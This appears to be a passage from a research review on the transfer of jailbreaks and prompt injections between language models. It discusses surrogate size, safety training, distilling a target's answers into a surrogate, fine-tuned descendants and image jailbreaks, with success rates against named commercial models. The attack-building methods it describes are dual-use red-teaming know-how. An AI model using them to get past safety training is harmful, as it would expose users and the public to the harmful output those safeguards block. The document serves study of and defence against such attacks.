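In this comparison, both the kind of attack and the access differ. Hofer and colleagues transferred only GCG's injections, so they did not measure how well TAP's readable injections for Qwen3-4B work on GPT-5. Their reading of the injections suggests that TAP's would transfer badly. On Qwen3-4B, text that claimed authority and told the agent to drop its task often worked on the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored such text and was more likely to follow instructions that looked like an ordinary part of the document it was reading. It also tended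 to ask the user for more details before acting, which defeats an attack that needs the agent to act alone. Far cruder injections already work on Qwen3-4B, so a search on that model does not select for ones that would get past these habits.

### Carrying attacks up and down

If that explanation is right, attacks found on a model that is hard to jailbreak should transfer to an easy one better than the reverse. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin et al., 2026) tested both directions among four open models. Its jailbreaks are invented conversations that lead up to a harmful request. The search for them needs only the model's replies and made up to 100 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests. A judge model scored the replies from 0 to 5, where 4 means a nearly complete set of harmful instructions.

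When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attacked the four models directly, at least one attempt scored 4 or more for every request on three of them and for 90% of requests on the fourth, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. The next table gives the percentage of successful conversations from each surrogate (rows) that scored 4 or more on each target (columns).

| Surrogate | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-120B |
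|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

On average, attacks transferred from a larger model to a smaller one 62% of the time and from a smaller to a larger one 30% of the time. In one exception, attacks built on gpt-oss-20B worked in 70% of attempts against the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, but only 8% of attacks transferred in the other direction.

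The results track resistance to attack more closely than model size. Averaged over the study's five attack methods, Qwen3-8B was the easiest model to break, followed by Llama 3.1 70B, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. In all six pairs, attacks transferred better from the more resistant model to the less resistant one, averaging 72% in that direction and 20% in the other. This is modest evidence, because ranking the models by size instead of resistance only swaps Llama and gpt-oss-20B. Ball and colleagues found the same pattern between Llama 3.2 1B and the larger but less resistant Qwen2.5 3B.

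The search procedure may explain this pattern, because it stops as soon as one conversation earns the top score. Ten attempts were enough to get a score of at least 4 on every request to Qwen3-8B, but on only 40% of requests to gpt-oss-120B. A conversation that worked on Qwen3-8B may be one of the first the search tried, while one that worked on gpt-oss-120B has usually been revised many times. One exception to the pattern is that attacks on Qwen3-8B did better when they came from Llama (92%) than from gpt-oss-120B (70%).

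Two features of the set-up could also have affected the results in the table. Qwen3-8B wrote the conversations for every surrogate, which may help explain why so many of them worked on it. gpt-oss-120B was both the main judge and one of the four models. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues leave checks by other judges and by people to later work.

*VERA-V* (2025), a study of jailbreaks on models that read images, also argues that attacks transfer well from larger to smaller models because stronger models require stronger attacks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were an exception. Attacks built on GPT-4o-mini usually worked on the larger GPT-4o, but attacks built on GPT-4o did not always work on GPT-4o-mini. *VERA-V* attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's stricter refusals, which again suggests that transfer depends on resistance to attack rather than parameter count.

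Downward transfer can also be misleading when the target would have complied without the attack. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) illustrates transfer with an AutoDAN jailbreak that worked on Llama 3 70B and on OPT-125m, a model with about a 560th as many parameters. OPT-125m has no safety training, so a harmful reply from it is weak evidence that the jailbreak works.

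### When attacks do carry up

Attacks transferred from smaller to larger models much more easily in *Not All Turns Matter* (2026). The attacker is a language model trained to hold a conversation with the target, and this trained attacker is then used on other targets. Unlike a fixed string, it can adjust each message to the target's last reply. The table gives its success rate with one attempt per request, as judged by HarmBench's classifier.

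| Trained against | Rate there | Tried on | Rate there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | Qwen2.5-72B | 64.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.8% | gpt-oss-20B | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84.1% | gpt-oss-120B | 75.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | Gemma 3 4B | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% |

The first two rows provide a comparison missing from Hofer and colleagues' study, because Llama 3.1 8B is an open model about as large as the surrogate. Switching to another developer's model of nearly the same size lowered attack success by 43 percentage points, while a tenfold increase in size within the Qwen family lowered it by 24. Llama may simply be harder to attack than Qwen. Greater resistance to attack can't fully explain the result for gpt-oss-20B, since an attacker trained directly against it succeeded 84.1% of the time.

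Both 2026 studies moved attacks from gpt-oss-20B to gpt-oss-120B, with success rates of 24% and 75.5%. Since both used the same two models, the size gap can't account for the difference, which must come from the kind of attack, the requests or the judge. A fixed conversation is probably less likely to succeed than an attacker that can respond, but the studies used different judges, so it is hard to say how much less likely.

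Fixed suffixes can fail across a much smaller size gap, as they did between Llama 2 7B and 13B in Meade and colleagues' tests. An attacker therefore can't predict from the size gap alone how well an attack will transfer.

### Larger surrogates

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the size of both the surrogate and the target. They built jailbreak images on Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters and tested them on Qwen2.5-VL with 3, 7 and 32 billion. The attacks generally transferred better when the surrogate was larger and when the target was smaller. Better open models make it possible for attackers to use larger surrogates.

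Cui and colleagues' test is one of the few that vary surrogate size within a model family while keeping the attack method the same, but it used only two surrogate sizes and one image per configuration. Huang and colleagues found that repeated searches for suffixes on the same model can produce attacks of very different strength, so one unusually strong image could account for the larger surrogate's advantage. Mao and colleagues found no consistent benefit from deeper surrogates in image classifiers.

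Cui and colleagues then tested the image built on the 7-billion-parameter model against commercial systems. The tests on newer models used different requests from those on the three small models, so only the gains over the no-attack baseline are comparable.

| Target | No attack | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
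| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The image added 10 to 14 percentage points on the three small models and 2 points on GPT-5, and it appeared to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 safer. Cui and colleagues describe transfer to the two frontier models as limited, but by a baseline-subtracted measure there was none. They attribute the limited transfer to the size gap, which they put at an order of magnitude, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes parameter counts for these models. Both frontier models are also newer and probably had more safety training than the small ones, so the results are consistent with the size explanation but don't test it.

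Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a much larger surrogate, gpt-oss-120B. They replayed the 40 conversations that had received the top score on that model on five closed models, without changes.

| Target | Scored 4 or 5 | Scored 5 | Scored 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.0% | 27.5% | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 17.5% | 4 of 40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% | 22.5% | 2 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% | 7.5% | 26 of 40 |
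| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% | 5.0% | 25 of 40 |

(The published scores for GPT-5 add up to 39 replies, so one may be missing.)

Three studies attacked GPT-5 with surrogates of different sizes, but their results are hard to compare by surrogate size because the attacks also differed. Hofer and colleagues used a surrogate with 4 billion parameters to try to make an agent perform an exact action, and succeeded less than 2% of the time. Cui and colleagues used an image and a surrogate with 7 billion parameters, and did no better than the baseline. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues used a surrogate with 120 billion parameters and succeeded 70% of the time, but their attacks were readable conversations, which tend to transfer better than gibberish. The 70% also has no baseline, because they did not send the closed models the plain requests. On the open models, the last message of the conversation,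 sent alone, already scored 4 or more 20% to 48% of the time.

Even with a large surrogate, the same 40 conversations that worked on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly drew refusals from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Sonnet. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that resistance to transfer depends mainly on a developer's safety training, not scale. The difference between developers supports this conclusion. They also conclude that the larger Opus was no safer than Sonnet, but this rests on 7 successes compared with 6, and Anthropic has not published either model's size.

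In *JailBound* (2026), neither size nor family seems to predict transfer well. Jailbreaks built on Qwen2.5-14B worked on 50.2% of tries against a Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters, 26.1% at 3 billion, 41.2% at 8 billion and 24.0% at 11 billion. All four targets are smaller than the surrogate. The rate for Qwen2.5-3B, from the surrogate's own family, was 37.7%, lower than for two of the Llama models. These rates aren't adjusted for how often each target answers plain requests without an attack, which may explain some of the variation. Closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the lowest rates, with Gemini models in between. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues found the same pattern for Anthropic and Google but not for OpenAI.

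### Size, capability and safety training

Direct attacks can help separate the effect of size from that of safety training, because they show whether larger models are harder to break. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on classifiers built from two families of open models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). The classifiers did tasks such as spotting spam and had not been trained to resist attacks.

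Larger size alone did not reliably protect a model. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia classifier and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to attack than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. But among Qwen2.5 chat models, which Alibaba had trained to refuse harmful requests, every increase in size made refusals harder to break.

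Howe and colleagues think safety training explains the contrast, because larger models learn more from each example of an attack. They checked this with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attacked a classifier and trained it on the results. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same resistance, although each round took more computing power. After training against strings at the end of the input, larger models also kept most of their resistance when the string moved slightly inward, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model of any size reliably resisted strings at the very beginning.

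This suggests a more specific version of the claim that transfer weakens with scale. A larger target may resist transferred attacks because safety training works better on it, and a large target with little safety training may be as easy to attack as a small one. Most attacks from the smaller gpt-oss-20B worked on Llama 3.1 70B, which fits that account. Howe and colleagues did not test transfer, though, so extending their results from direct to transferred attacks is an inference.

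A surrogate's safety training also seems to matter. Cui and colleagues tried several surrogates and found that attacks transferred less well from LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 80% of one set of harmful requests without any attack. It is the same size as their main surrogate, so parameter count can't explain the difference. They attribute it to weak safety training, which would leave the search for an attack little to overcome.

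For agents, by contrast, greater capability can make attacks more likely to succeed. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, Gemma3-4B was harder to hijack than Qwen3-4B, but it also completed fewer of its users' ordinary tasks. A model that often fails to use an email tool correctly will also often fail to send the attacker's email. A more capable target of the same size could therefore be more vulnerable to a transferred injection, and a low attack success rate on a weak model is poor evidence of safety.

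The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate because Qwen3-235B and its Thinking variant have the same size and developer, and the variant reasons at length before it acts. Single-task injections succeeded 2.7 percentage points less often on the Thinking variant, and universal injections 7.3 points less often. With only 20 task pairings, the smaller difference could be due to chance, and the variant's training may differ in other ways, so extended reasoning seems to offer at most a modest benefit here.

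A test of whether transfer strengthens with scale has to increase the size of surrogate and target together. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) comes close, with models of 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. It measures how vulnerable each model is to each prompt and correlates the results between pairs of models. At 1 billion parameters, the typical correlation was 0.985 for pairs with a common ancestor and 0.813 for pairs that shared only a training recipe. The average for pairs with a common ancestor hardly changed with size, but the gap between the two kinds of pair was 0.03 to 0.04 wider at the smaller sizes. Models that shared only a recipe therefore broke on slightly more similar prompts as they grew.

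That effect is small, though in the direction the convergence theory predicts, and it may not be real. The small models' vulnerability varied less from prompt to prompt, which alone lowers a correlation. The gap also depends on how a success is scored. It narrowed with size when a classifier checked for refusals, but on two other measures it was smaller at 150 million parameters than at 1 billion. Even the largest of these models has only a quarter as many parameters as the surrogate Hofer and colleagues used.

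## Shared training and distillation as channels for transfer

Identically trained models of up to 1 billion parameters are vulnerable to much the same prompts, and the overlap is greater if they share an ancestor. The chat models in public use are related in messier ways. Companies fine-tune models that other companies released, developers train on the answers of a rival's chatbot, and most train on similar web text. Any of these links could pass a weakness from one model to another.

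Angell and colleagues first checked whether models that process ordinary text similarly are also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. They then made pairs of models more similar and tested whether jailbreaks transferred better between them.

### A score for how alike two models are

Their score is the neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used as evidence that models converge. They gave each model the same 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, and recorded its activations at the last token of each prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For every prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. If an arrow runs from each prompt to each of its neighbours, the arrows form a graph $G_f$ for model $f$. The similarity of two models is the number of arrows they share divided by the number that appear in either graph:

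$$m(f, f') = \frac{|G_f \cap G_{f'}|}{|G_f \cup G_{f'}|}$$

For example, four prompts might ask for a cake recipe, a bread recipe, a poem and a song, with an arrow from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. In the first model's graph, the two recipes point to each other, and so do the poem and the song. The second model's graph is the same except that the poem points to the bread recipe. The two graphs share three of the five distinct arrows, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

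A score of $m$ means the models share, on average, a fraction $2m/(1+m)$ of each prompt's neighbours. At 0.5, they share about 67 of the 100. Two models that chose neighbours at random would share about one, for a score of 0.005. Angell and colleagues rarely saw scores above 0.5.

The measure works for models with different tokenisers and different numbers of activations, because it uses only the lists of neighbours. Angell and colleagues chose harmless prompts so that the score would not depend on what each model refuses. But they chose the layer four-fifths of the way through each model because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it is.

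### Twenty models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts

The 20 open-weight models all date from 2024. Seven are Llama models (versions 3 to 3.3, with 1 to 70 billion parameters), seven are Gemma models (versions 1 to 2, 2 to 27 billion) and six are Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 32 billion). The prompts came from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-4o-mini scored the more than two million responses with the StrongREJECT rubric.

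For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues calculated how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other (the AUROC), then averaged the two directions. Their count of 380 pairs includes each pair once in each direction, so averaging leaves 190 distinct comparisons.

No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC. Among pairs with low similarity, AUROC varied and was sometimes high. High similarity therefore looks sufficient but not necessary for predictable transfer. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the relationship was tighter and closer to linear, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale.

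That last result comes from six models, which form 15 pairs. Three of the six are successive versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters, and four of the 15 pairs are within the same family. In a talk on the work, Angell (2026) showed that models from different families were generally less similar. The trend across the 15 pairs could therefore mostly reflect whether two models belong to the same family, and models from different families also differ in their safety training.

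A high AUROC also doesn't mean many jailbreaks transferred, and most of them had fairly low success rates, according to Angell. Some of the agreement between dissimilar models may come from the benchmark, since a strategy that garbles a request will fail on almost every model and an easy request will succeed on many.

The scores are also noisy. For nearly one prompt in five, the same model's ten responses included both a complete failure and a full success. Angell said ten samples were far too few to catch rare harmful responses, so some of the prompts the study counts as failures would have worked with more attempts.

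A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model before refusal training and the same model afterwards would have almost the same neighbours for harmless prompts, but one would answer harmful requests and the other would refuse them. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. He argued that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is stronger evidence. This is a fair reply to the question of whether shared representations matter at all, but it doesn't help an attacker whose surrogate and target have similar representations and different safety training.

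### Training a surrogate on harmless answers

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues changed the similarity. They chose three pairs of models from different families and trained the smaller one, the surrogate, to imitate the larger one, the target:

- Qwen2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B
- Llama 3.2 3B learned from Qwen2.5 7B
- Qwen2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B

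The surrogate trained for one epoch on the target's answers to the 52,000 harmless instructions in Alpaca. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's refusals, so Angell and colleagues mixed in 5,120 refusals that the surrogate had written before the training. The target received no harmful requests. An attacker who used this method on a closed model would therefore look like an ordinary customer who asks many questions, whereas one who tested jailbreaks on it directly would risk losing the account.

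Similarity rose most for the third pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training, and similarity levelled off well before the end.

As a control, they distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into a 3-billion-parameter one, and the similarity hardly changed. They suggest that the smaller model's capacity limits how similar it can become to the larger one. They also note that small models in a family are often distilled from a larger one or trained on the same data, so the pair may already have shared most of what distillation can pass on. The control concerns only similarity, so it doesn't show whether attack transfer changed.

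### What improved, and by how much

To measure transfer, Angell and colleagues kept the jailbreaks whose mean score on the surrogate, $\mu_S$, was at least some threshold $\tau$, and averaged their results on the target:

$$\frac{1}{|A_\tau|}\sum_{\tilde{x} \in A_\tau} \delta_T(\tilde{x}), \qquad A_\tau = \{\tilde{x} : \mu_S(\tilde{x}) \ge \tau\}$$

Here $\delta_T$ is the best score among ten responses from the target. They tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9, first with the 10,329 fixed prompts, and transfer rose for every pair at every threshold. Angell described these gains as "a little bit marginal", though they were larger for the pair with the largest models.

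The target and the prompts did not change during the training, so each prompt was exactly as effective against the target afterwards as before. The formula therefore shows that the average could rise only because different prompts now passed the threshold on the surrogate. Suppose 100 prompts are strong on the surrogate and 40 of them work on the target. If the training makes the surrogate resist 30 of the 60 that fail on the target, 40 of the remaining 70 transfer, and the rate rises from 40% to 57% without any new success. The surrogate is now better for testing prompts in advance, which is useful to someone who wants to send few failed attempts, but the jailbreaks are no stronger.

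One jailbreak seems to have behaved this way. AIM, the role-playing template that OpenAI appears to have trained its models against, worked very well on Qwen2.5 7B, with a mean score of almost 0.9 over the 313 requests. Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted it. As Qwen learned from Llama's harmless answers, AIM became much weaker against Qwen too. Angell compared this to subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's seemingly unrelated output picks up one of its traits, such as a fondness for owls.

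Angell presented AIM as an example and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. It was the only strategy on which he reported this effect, and it had the widest gap in success between models. Qwen's training data also included thousands of its own refusals, which could have made it more cautious regardless of what it learned from Llama. When a listener asked whether the resistance came from the teacher or was just a side effect of more training, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

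The second experiment is better evidence of stronger attacks, because the attacks were new. Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each surrogate before and after the training and tried the suffixes on the target. Suffixes from the trained surrogates transferred better at every threshold. The improvement was small for the smallest pair, but Angell reported a relative gain of almost 50% for a larger pair and more for the largest. Part of the gain may again come from filtering, since the comparison included only suffixes that were strong on the surrogate. Angell and colleagues also used the best saved copy of each trained surrogate, and if they judged "best" by success on the target, an attacker would do somewhat worse.

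With only three pairs, it is hard to say why larger models gained more. The surrogate and the target increased in size together across the pairs, and the largest pair also had the largest rise in similarity. Angell guessed that the surrogate's size mattered more.

### What the intervention establishes

The experiment shows that training a surrogate on a target's harmless answers can make it more useful for attacking that target. This supports Zou and colleagues' suspicion that Vicuna was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5 because it had learned from ChatGPT. It also suggests that Papernot and colleagues' old method for copying image classifiers could work for chat models, though it would take tens of thousands of questions instead of a few hundred.

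It is weaker evidence that similar representations cause transfer, because training on another model's answers also changes a surrogate's wording, how it follows instructions and perhaps what it refuses. Any of these changes could make attacks transfer better. Transfer also didn't closely track similarity during training. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at a single layer, which is possible, but we would also expect it if similarity were only a rough sign of what makes attacks transfer.

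A further control, training a surrogate on a third model's answers, would help separate these explanations. If attacks built on that surrogate worked just as well against the target, the gain would come from the extra training rather than from imitating the target. The control within the Llama family doesn't test this.

The final conference version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026), attributes transfer to shared representations "rather than incidental flaws". Gupta and colleagues' representation attacks failed to transfer between independent models, which is a reason to read this claim narrowly. For a text jailbreak to transfer, the models only need to respond to text in similar ways, and shared neighbours may be a symptom of that similarity.

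The targets were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, each at most about 2.3 times as large as its surrogate. None was protected by a company's filters. Frontier systems are probably much larger than any open model an attacker would train this way, and the gain from imitation might shrink as the size gap grows.

### From a released model to its descendants

A fine-tuned model is much more closely related to its source than an imitation is, because it starts from the source's weights. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether jailbreaks built on a released model work on the models that other people make from it. They imagine a company that adapts an open model and keeps the result private. The attacker knows which open model the company started with, but can't see the adapted model or test prompts on it.

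Tan and colleagues used eight chat models from 2023 and 2024, seven with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. They call these models "pretrained", but they are finished chat models that already refuse harmful requests. They made five descendants of each model by fine-tuning it separately on five datasets: two of general instructions, two of programming and one of school mathematics. They then tried 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and used a classifier to judge the results. They counted an attack as transferring only if it worked on both the released model and the descendant, and calculated the transfer rate as a share of all attacks, including those that failed on the released model.

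The table gives the average success of GCG suffixes on the five descendants, grouped by the surrogate on which Tan and colleagues built the suffixes. The last column uses the same surrogate in every row, an ensemble of Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B.

| Released model | Built on the descendant itself | Built on the released model | Built on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
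| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek LLM 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 19.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 9.8% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 21.8% |

Suffixes built on the released model were 32% to 56% as successful as those built on the descendant. Excluding the first row, where the ensemble contains the released model, the released model was a better surrogate than the ensemble (last column) in six of the seven remaining rows. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5 (30.0% against 2.8%). The ensemble did better only for DeepSeek, which was also an odd case in the suffix tests between open models.

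In the Llama 2 rows, the suffixes worked well on descendants of Llama 2 7B because the ensemble includes that model. They succeeded on 0.6% of requests to descendants of Llama 2 13B, which has the same developer and training recipe but different weights. Meade and colleagues had also found no transfer between the two sizes. For these suffixes, inheriting weights mattered far more than belonging to the same family.

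Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, and a descendant that answered harmful requests without any attack would look as if it had inherited a weakness. Tan and colleagues give no rate for plain requests alongside these results, but the rates of 0.6% to 2.8% in the last column suggest that at least those descendants still refused almost everything. DAN, a well-known hand-written jailbreak, also worked on at most 9% of requests to any group of descendants.

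Readable attacks kept more of their success rate when transferred, which fits the earlier evidence that readable prompts transfer better than gibberish. AutoDAN prompts built on DeepSeek succeeded on 78.6% of requests to its descendants, compared with 100% for prompts built on the descendants themselves. Across the eight released models, transferred AutoDAN prompts succeeded 39% to 79% as often as those built directly on the target.

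### Attacks designed for descendants

An attacker who has the released model can also fine-tune it on several tasks of their own and look for jailbreaks that survive all of them. Tan and colleagues tried this with a method that learns, from the released model's activations, which jailbreaks are likely to survive fine-tuning. For each test, they set one descendant aside and let the method learn from the other four. It succeeded on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests to the descendants it had not seen, well above GCG built on the released model and also above GCG built directly on the descendants. The direct GCG rates in the table therefore show how well one search method did on those models, not an upper limit on attack success.

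The method relies on a signal that appeared in the deeper layers. For Llama 2 7B, a simple classifier was about 75% accurate or better at predicting which jailbreaks would work on an unseen descendant. That accuracy is hard to interpret unless successes and failures were about equally common. The higher success of the attacks is better evidence that the signal is real.

The results changed little with other ways of adapting a model. Among the descendants that learned from general instructions, the attack succeeded on 66% to 85% of requests when developers trained only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), and on 57% to 86% when they compressed the model to lower numerical precision. Adding RLHF after fine-tuning lowered the rates for these descendants by 5 to 13 percentage points, to between 54% and 76%.

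These stronger attacks depended less on a shared origin. When Tan and colleagues built them on one released model and tried them on descendants of another, many combinations still succeeded more than 60% of the time. Attacks built on the true ancestor usually did best, except for Qwen 7B's, which worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on its own. Llama 2 13B was a poor surrogate for the others, with an average success rate of about 37%. How much a shared ancestor appears to matter can therefore depend on the attack. It looked essential with ordinary suffixes, which barely worked on models with a different ancestor, but only helpful with the stronger attacks.

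### Shared data without shared weights

The effect of training two models on the same text is harder to isolate. Szegedy and colleagues could split one image collection in half, but developers of chat models seldom publish their full training data, so researchers can't easily measure the overlap between two released models, let alone vary it.

Training on a common teacher's answers is a special case of shared data. Zou and colleagues' results with surrogates trained on Claude's outputs are suggestive, but they average over several closed models. Angell and colleagues came closer to the right test by measuring transfer to the same model the surrogate had imitated, but their targets were open models. Together, the two studies make it plausible that imitating a closed model helps attacks transfer to it, but they don't show how much it would help against a current one.

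Angell and colleagues' method also limits what their result shows about data in general. Each model in a pair had already finished its own pretraining on roughly trillions of words, so 52,000 answers were a tiny addition. They still changed the neighbours of harmless prompts a great deal, which suggests that the measure responds strongly to how a model answers instructions, which it learns late in training. The measure reveals less about what the models learned from the web.

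### How much of the gap between families this explains

Shared training is the obvious candidate to explain why Hofer and colleagues' injections worked on larger Qwen3 models but mostly failed on closed models from other developers. Evidence from descendants of released models supports this explanation, but descendants inherit their parent's safety training along with everything else it learned, so the evidence can't show whether the safety training or the rest matters more.

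Adding RLHF to a descendant weakened Tan and colleagues' attack by 5 to 13 points, while building the attack on Llama 2 13B instead of the true ancestor often weakened it much more. This rough comparison would suggest that a model's origin matters more than its later training, but the RLHF in their experiment was a short addition to a small model, and a company preparing a commercial product would do far more.

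Imitation alone would probably not close the gap. If a suffix or injection works on a closed model 2% of the time, a relative gain of 50% raises the success rate to 3%, still far below the rates Hofer and colleagues saw within the Qwen family. The largest pair in Angell and colleagues' study gained more than 50%, and a surrogate that learned from millions of answers might gain even more. But Angell and colleagues measured jailbreaks on models without filters, and applying their gains to agents such as GPT-5 requires several assumptions that nobody has tested together.

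## Image attacks on models that read pictures and text

Most attacks on language models so far have used text, but many chat models now also accept pictures. Finding an attack is easier with pictures than with text because an attacker can follow the gradient pixel by pixel. Attacks on image classifiers often transfer to other models, so researchers had good reason to expect that a picture built on an open model would jailbreak a closed one.

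### How a picture reaches the language model

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns them into lists of numbers. A connector, usually a small neural network, converts those lists into the kind of embeddings the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text. Developers usually start with an existing encoder and language model and train them to work together. A popular encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained it on pictures and captions from the web to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers.

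An attacker can aim at the language model or only at the encoder. To get past refusals, the attacker looks for an image $v$ that makes harmful answers more likely, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(y_n \mid x_n, v)$$

where $x_n$ is a harmful request, $y_n$ a harmful answer to it, and $m$ runs over the surrogate models. This is close to what GCG does, with pixels in place of a suffix.

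To make a model describe a picture wrongly, the attacker can ignore the language model. Let $f_i$ be the $i$-th of $T$ image encoders, $x$ a photograph of a pizza and $x_{\text{tar}}$ a photograph of elephants. The attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the encoders treat the pizza like the elephants:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\, f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

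Here $\epsilon$ limits how much any pixel may change. If the target's encoder responds to the image as the surrogates do, its language model will describe elephants while working normally.

### Jailbreak images on more than 40 open models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of the first kind of attack in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they trained themselves. Each model combined one of three encoder set-ups with a language model from the Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma family. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, rated how harmful and how helpful the answers were.

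The researchers first attacked 30 of the models one at a time. The search broke each one in fewer than 500 steps, but the images had little or no effect on any other model. It made no difference whether the surrogate and target shared an encoder or a language model, or whether the language model had been through safety training.

Optimizing an image against several models at once did not make it transfer either. Schaeffer and colleagues built one image for each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group, even on requests the search had not used, but no models outside the group. Jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, which is surprising if the search has to find a weakness that all eight share.

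They suggest that an image gives the search too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens allows roughly $10^{100}$ possibilities, while an image with 512 by 512 pixels and three colour values per pixel allows $256^{786{,}432}$, or about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$. With so many possibilities, the search may be able to fit the image to each of the eight models separately.

### The few cases that worked

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image attacks transferred only between nearly identical models. They tested nine models that started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed in one detail of their later training.

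- When the targets had learned from the surrogate's data plus one or two further datasets, the image raised their harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The score on the surrogate was about 87.5%.
- When the target was the surrogate itself after more training on the same data, transfer faded as training continued. After three passes through the data instead of one, the score was about 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack.
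- When the target's developers had trained the connector alone before training it together with the language model, nothing transferred.

Attacking several near-copies at once worked much better. Images built on eight of the nine models raised the ninth's score almost to the maximum, unless the ninth was the one with the separately trained connector. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends critically on how a model passes the encoder's output to its language model. That agrees with Gupta and colleagues' explanation that a change to a model's internal representation transfers only if the two models use the same coordinates.

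An attacker is unlikely to have eight near-copies of a closed commercial model, but might have some if a company had adapted an open model and kept the result private, as in Tan and colleagues' scenario. Schaeffer and colleagues say that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated searches, and they do not claim that transferable jailbreak images are impossible. Cui and colleagues' later gains on small commercial models show that some transfer is possible.

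### The same failure in a different design

Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found the same thing with models that have no separate connector. Meta's Chameleon models convert a picture into 1,024 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and are trained on text and pictures together from the start. Rounding to the nearest token blocks the gradient, so they trained a small network to approximate that step and computed gradients through it. One version, the embedding shortcut, feeds embeddings directly to the language model, and the other, the one-hot shortcut, feeds it a weighted mixture of tokens.

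The attack images and GCG text strings were built on Chameleon-7B using ten harmful requests and tested on 80 others. The table gives the percentage of those 80 on which the attacks succeeded.

| Input | Chameleon-7B (surrogate) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 72.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Image, one-hot shortcut | 53.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
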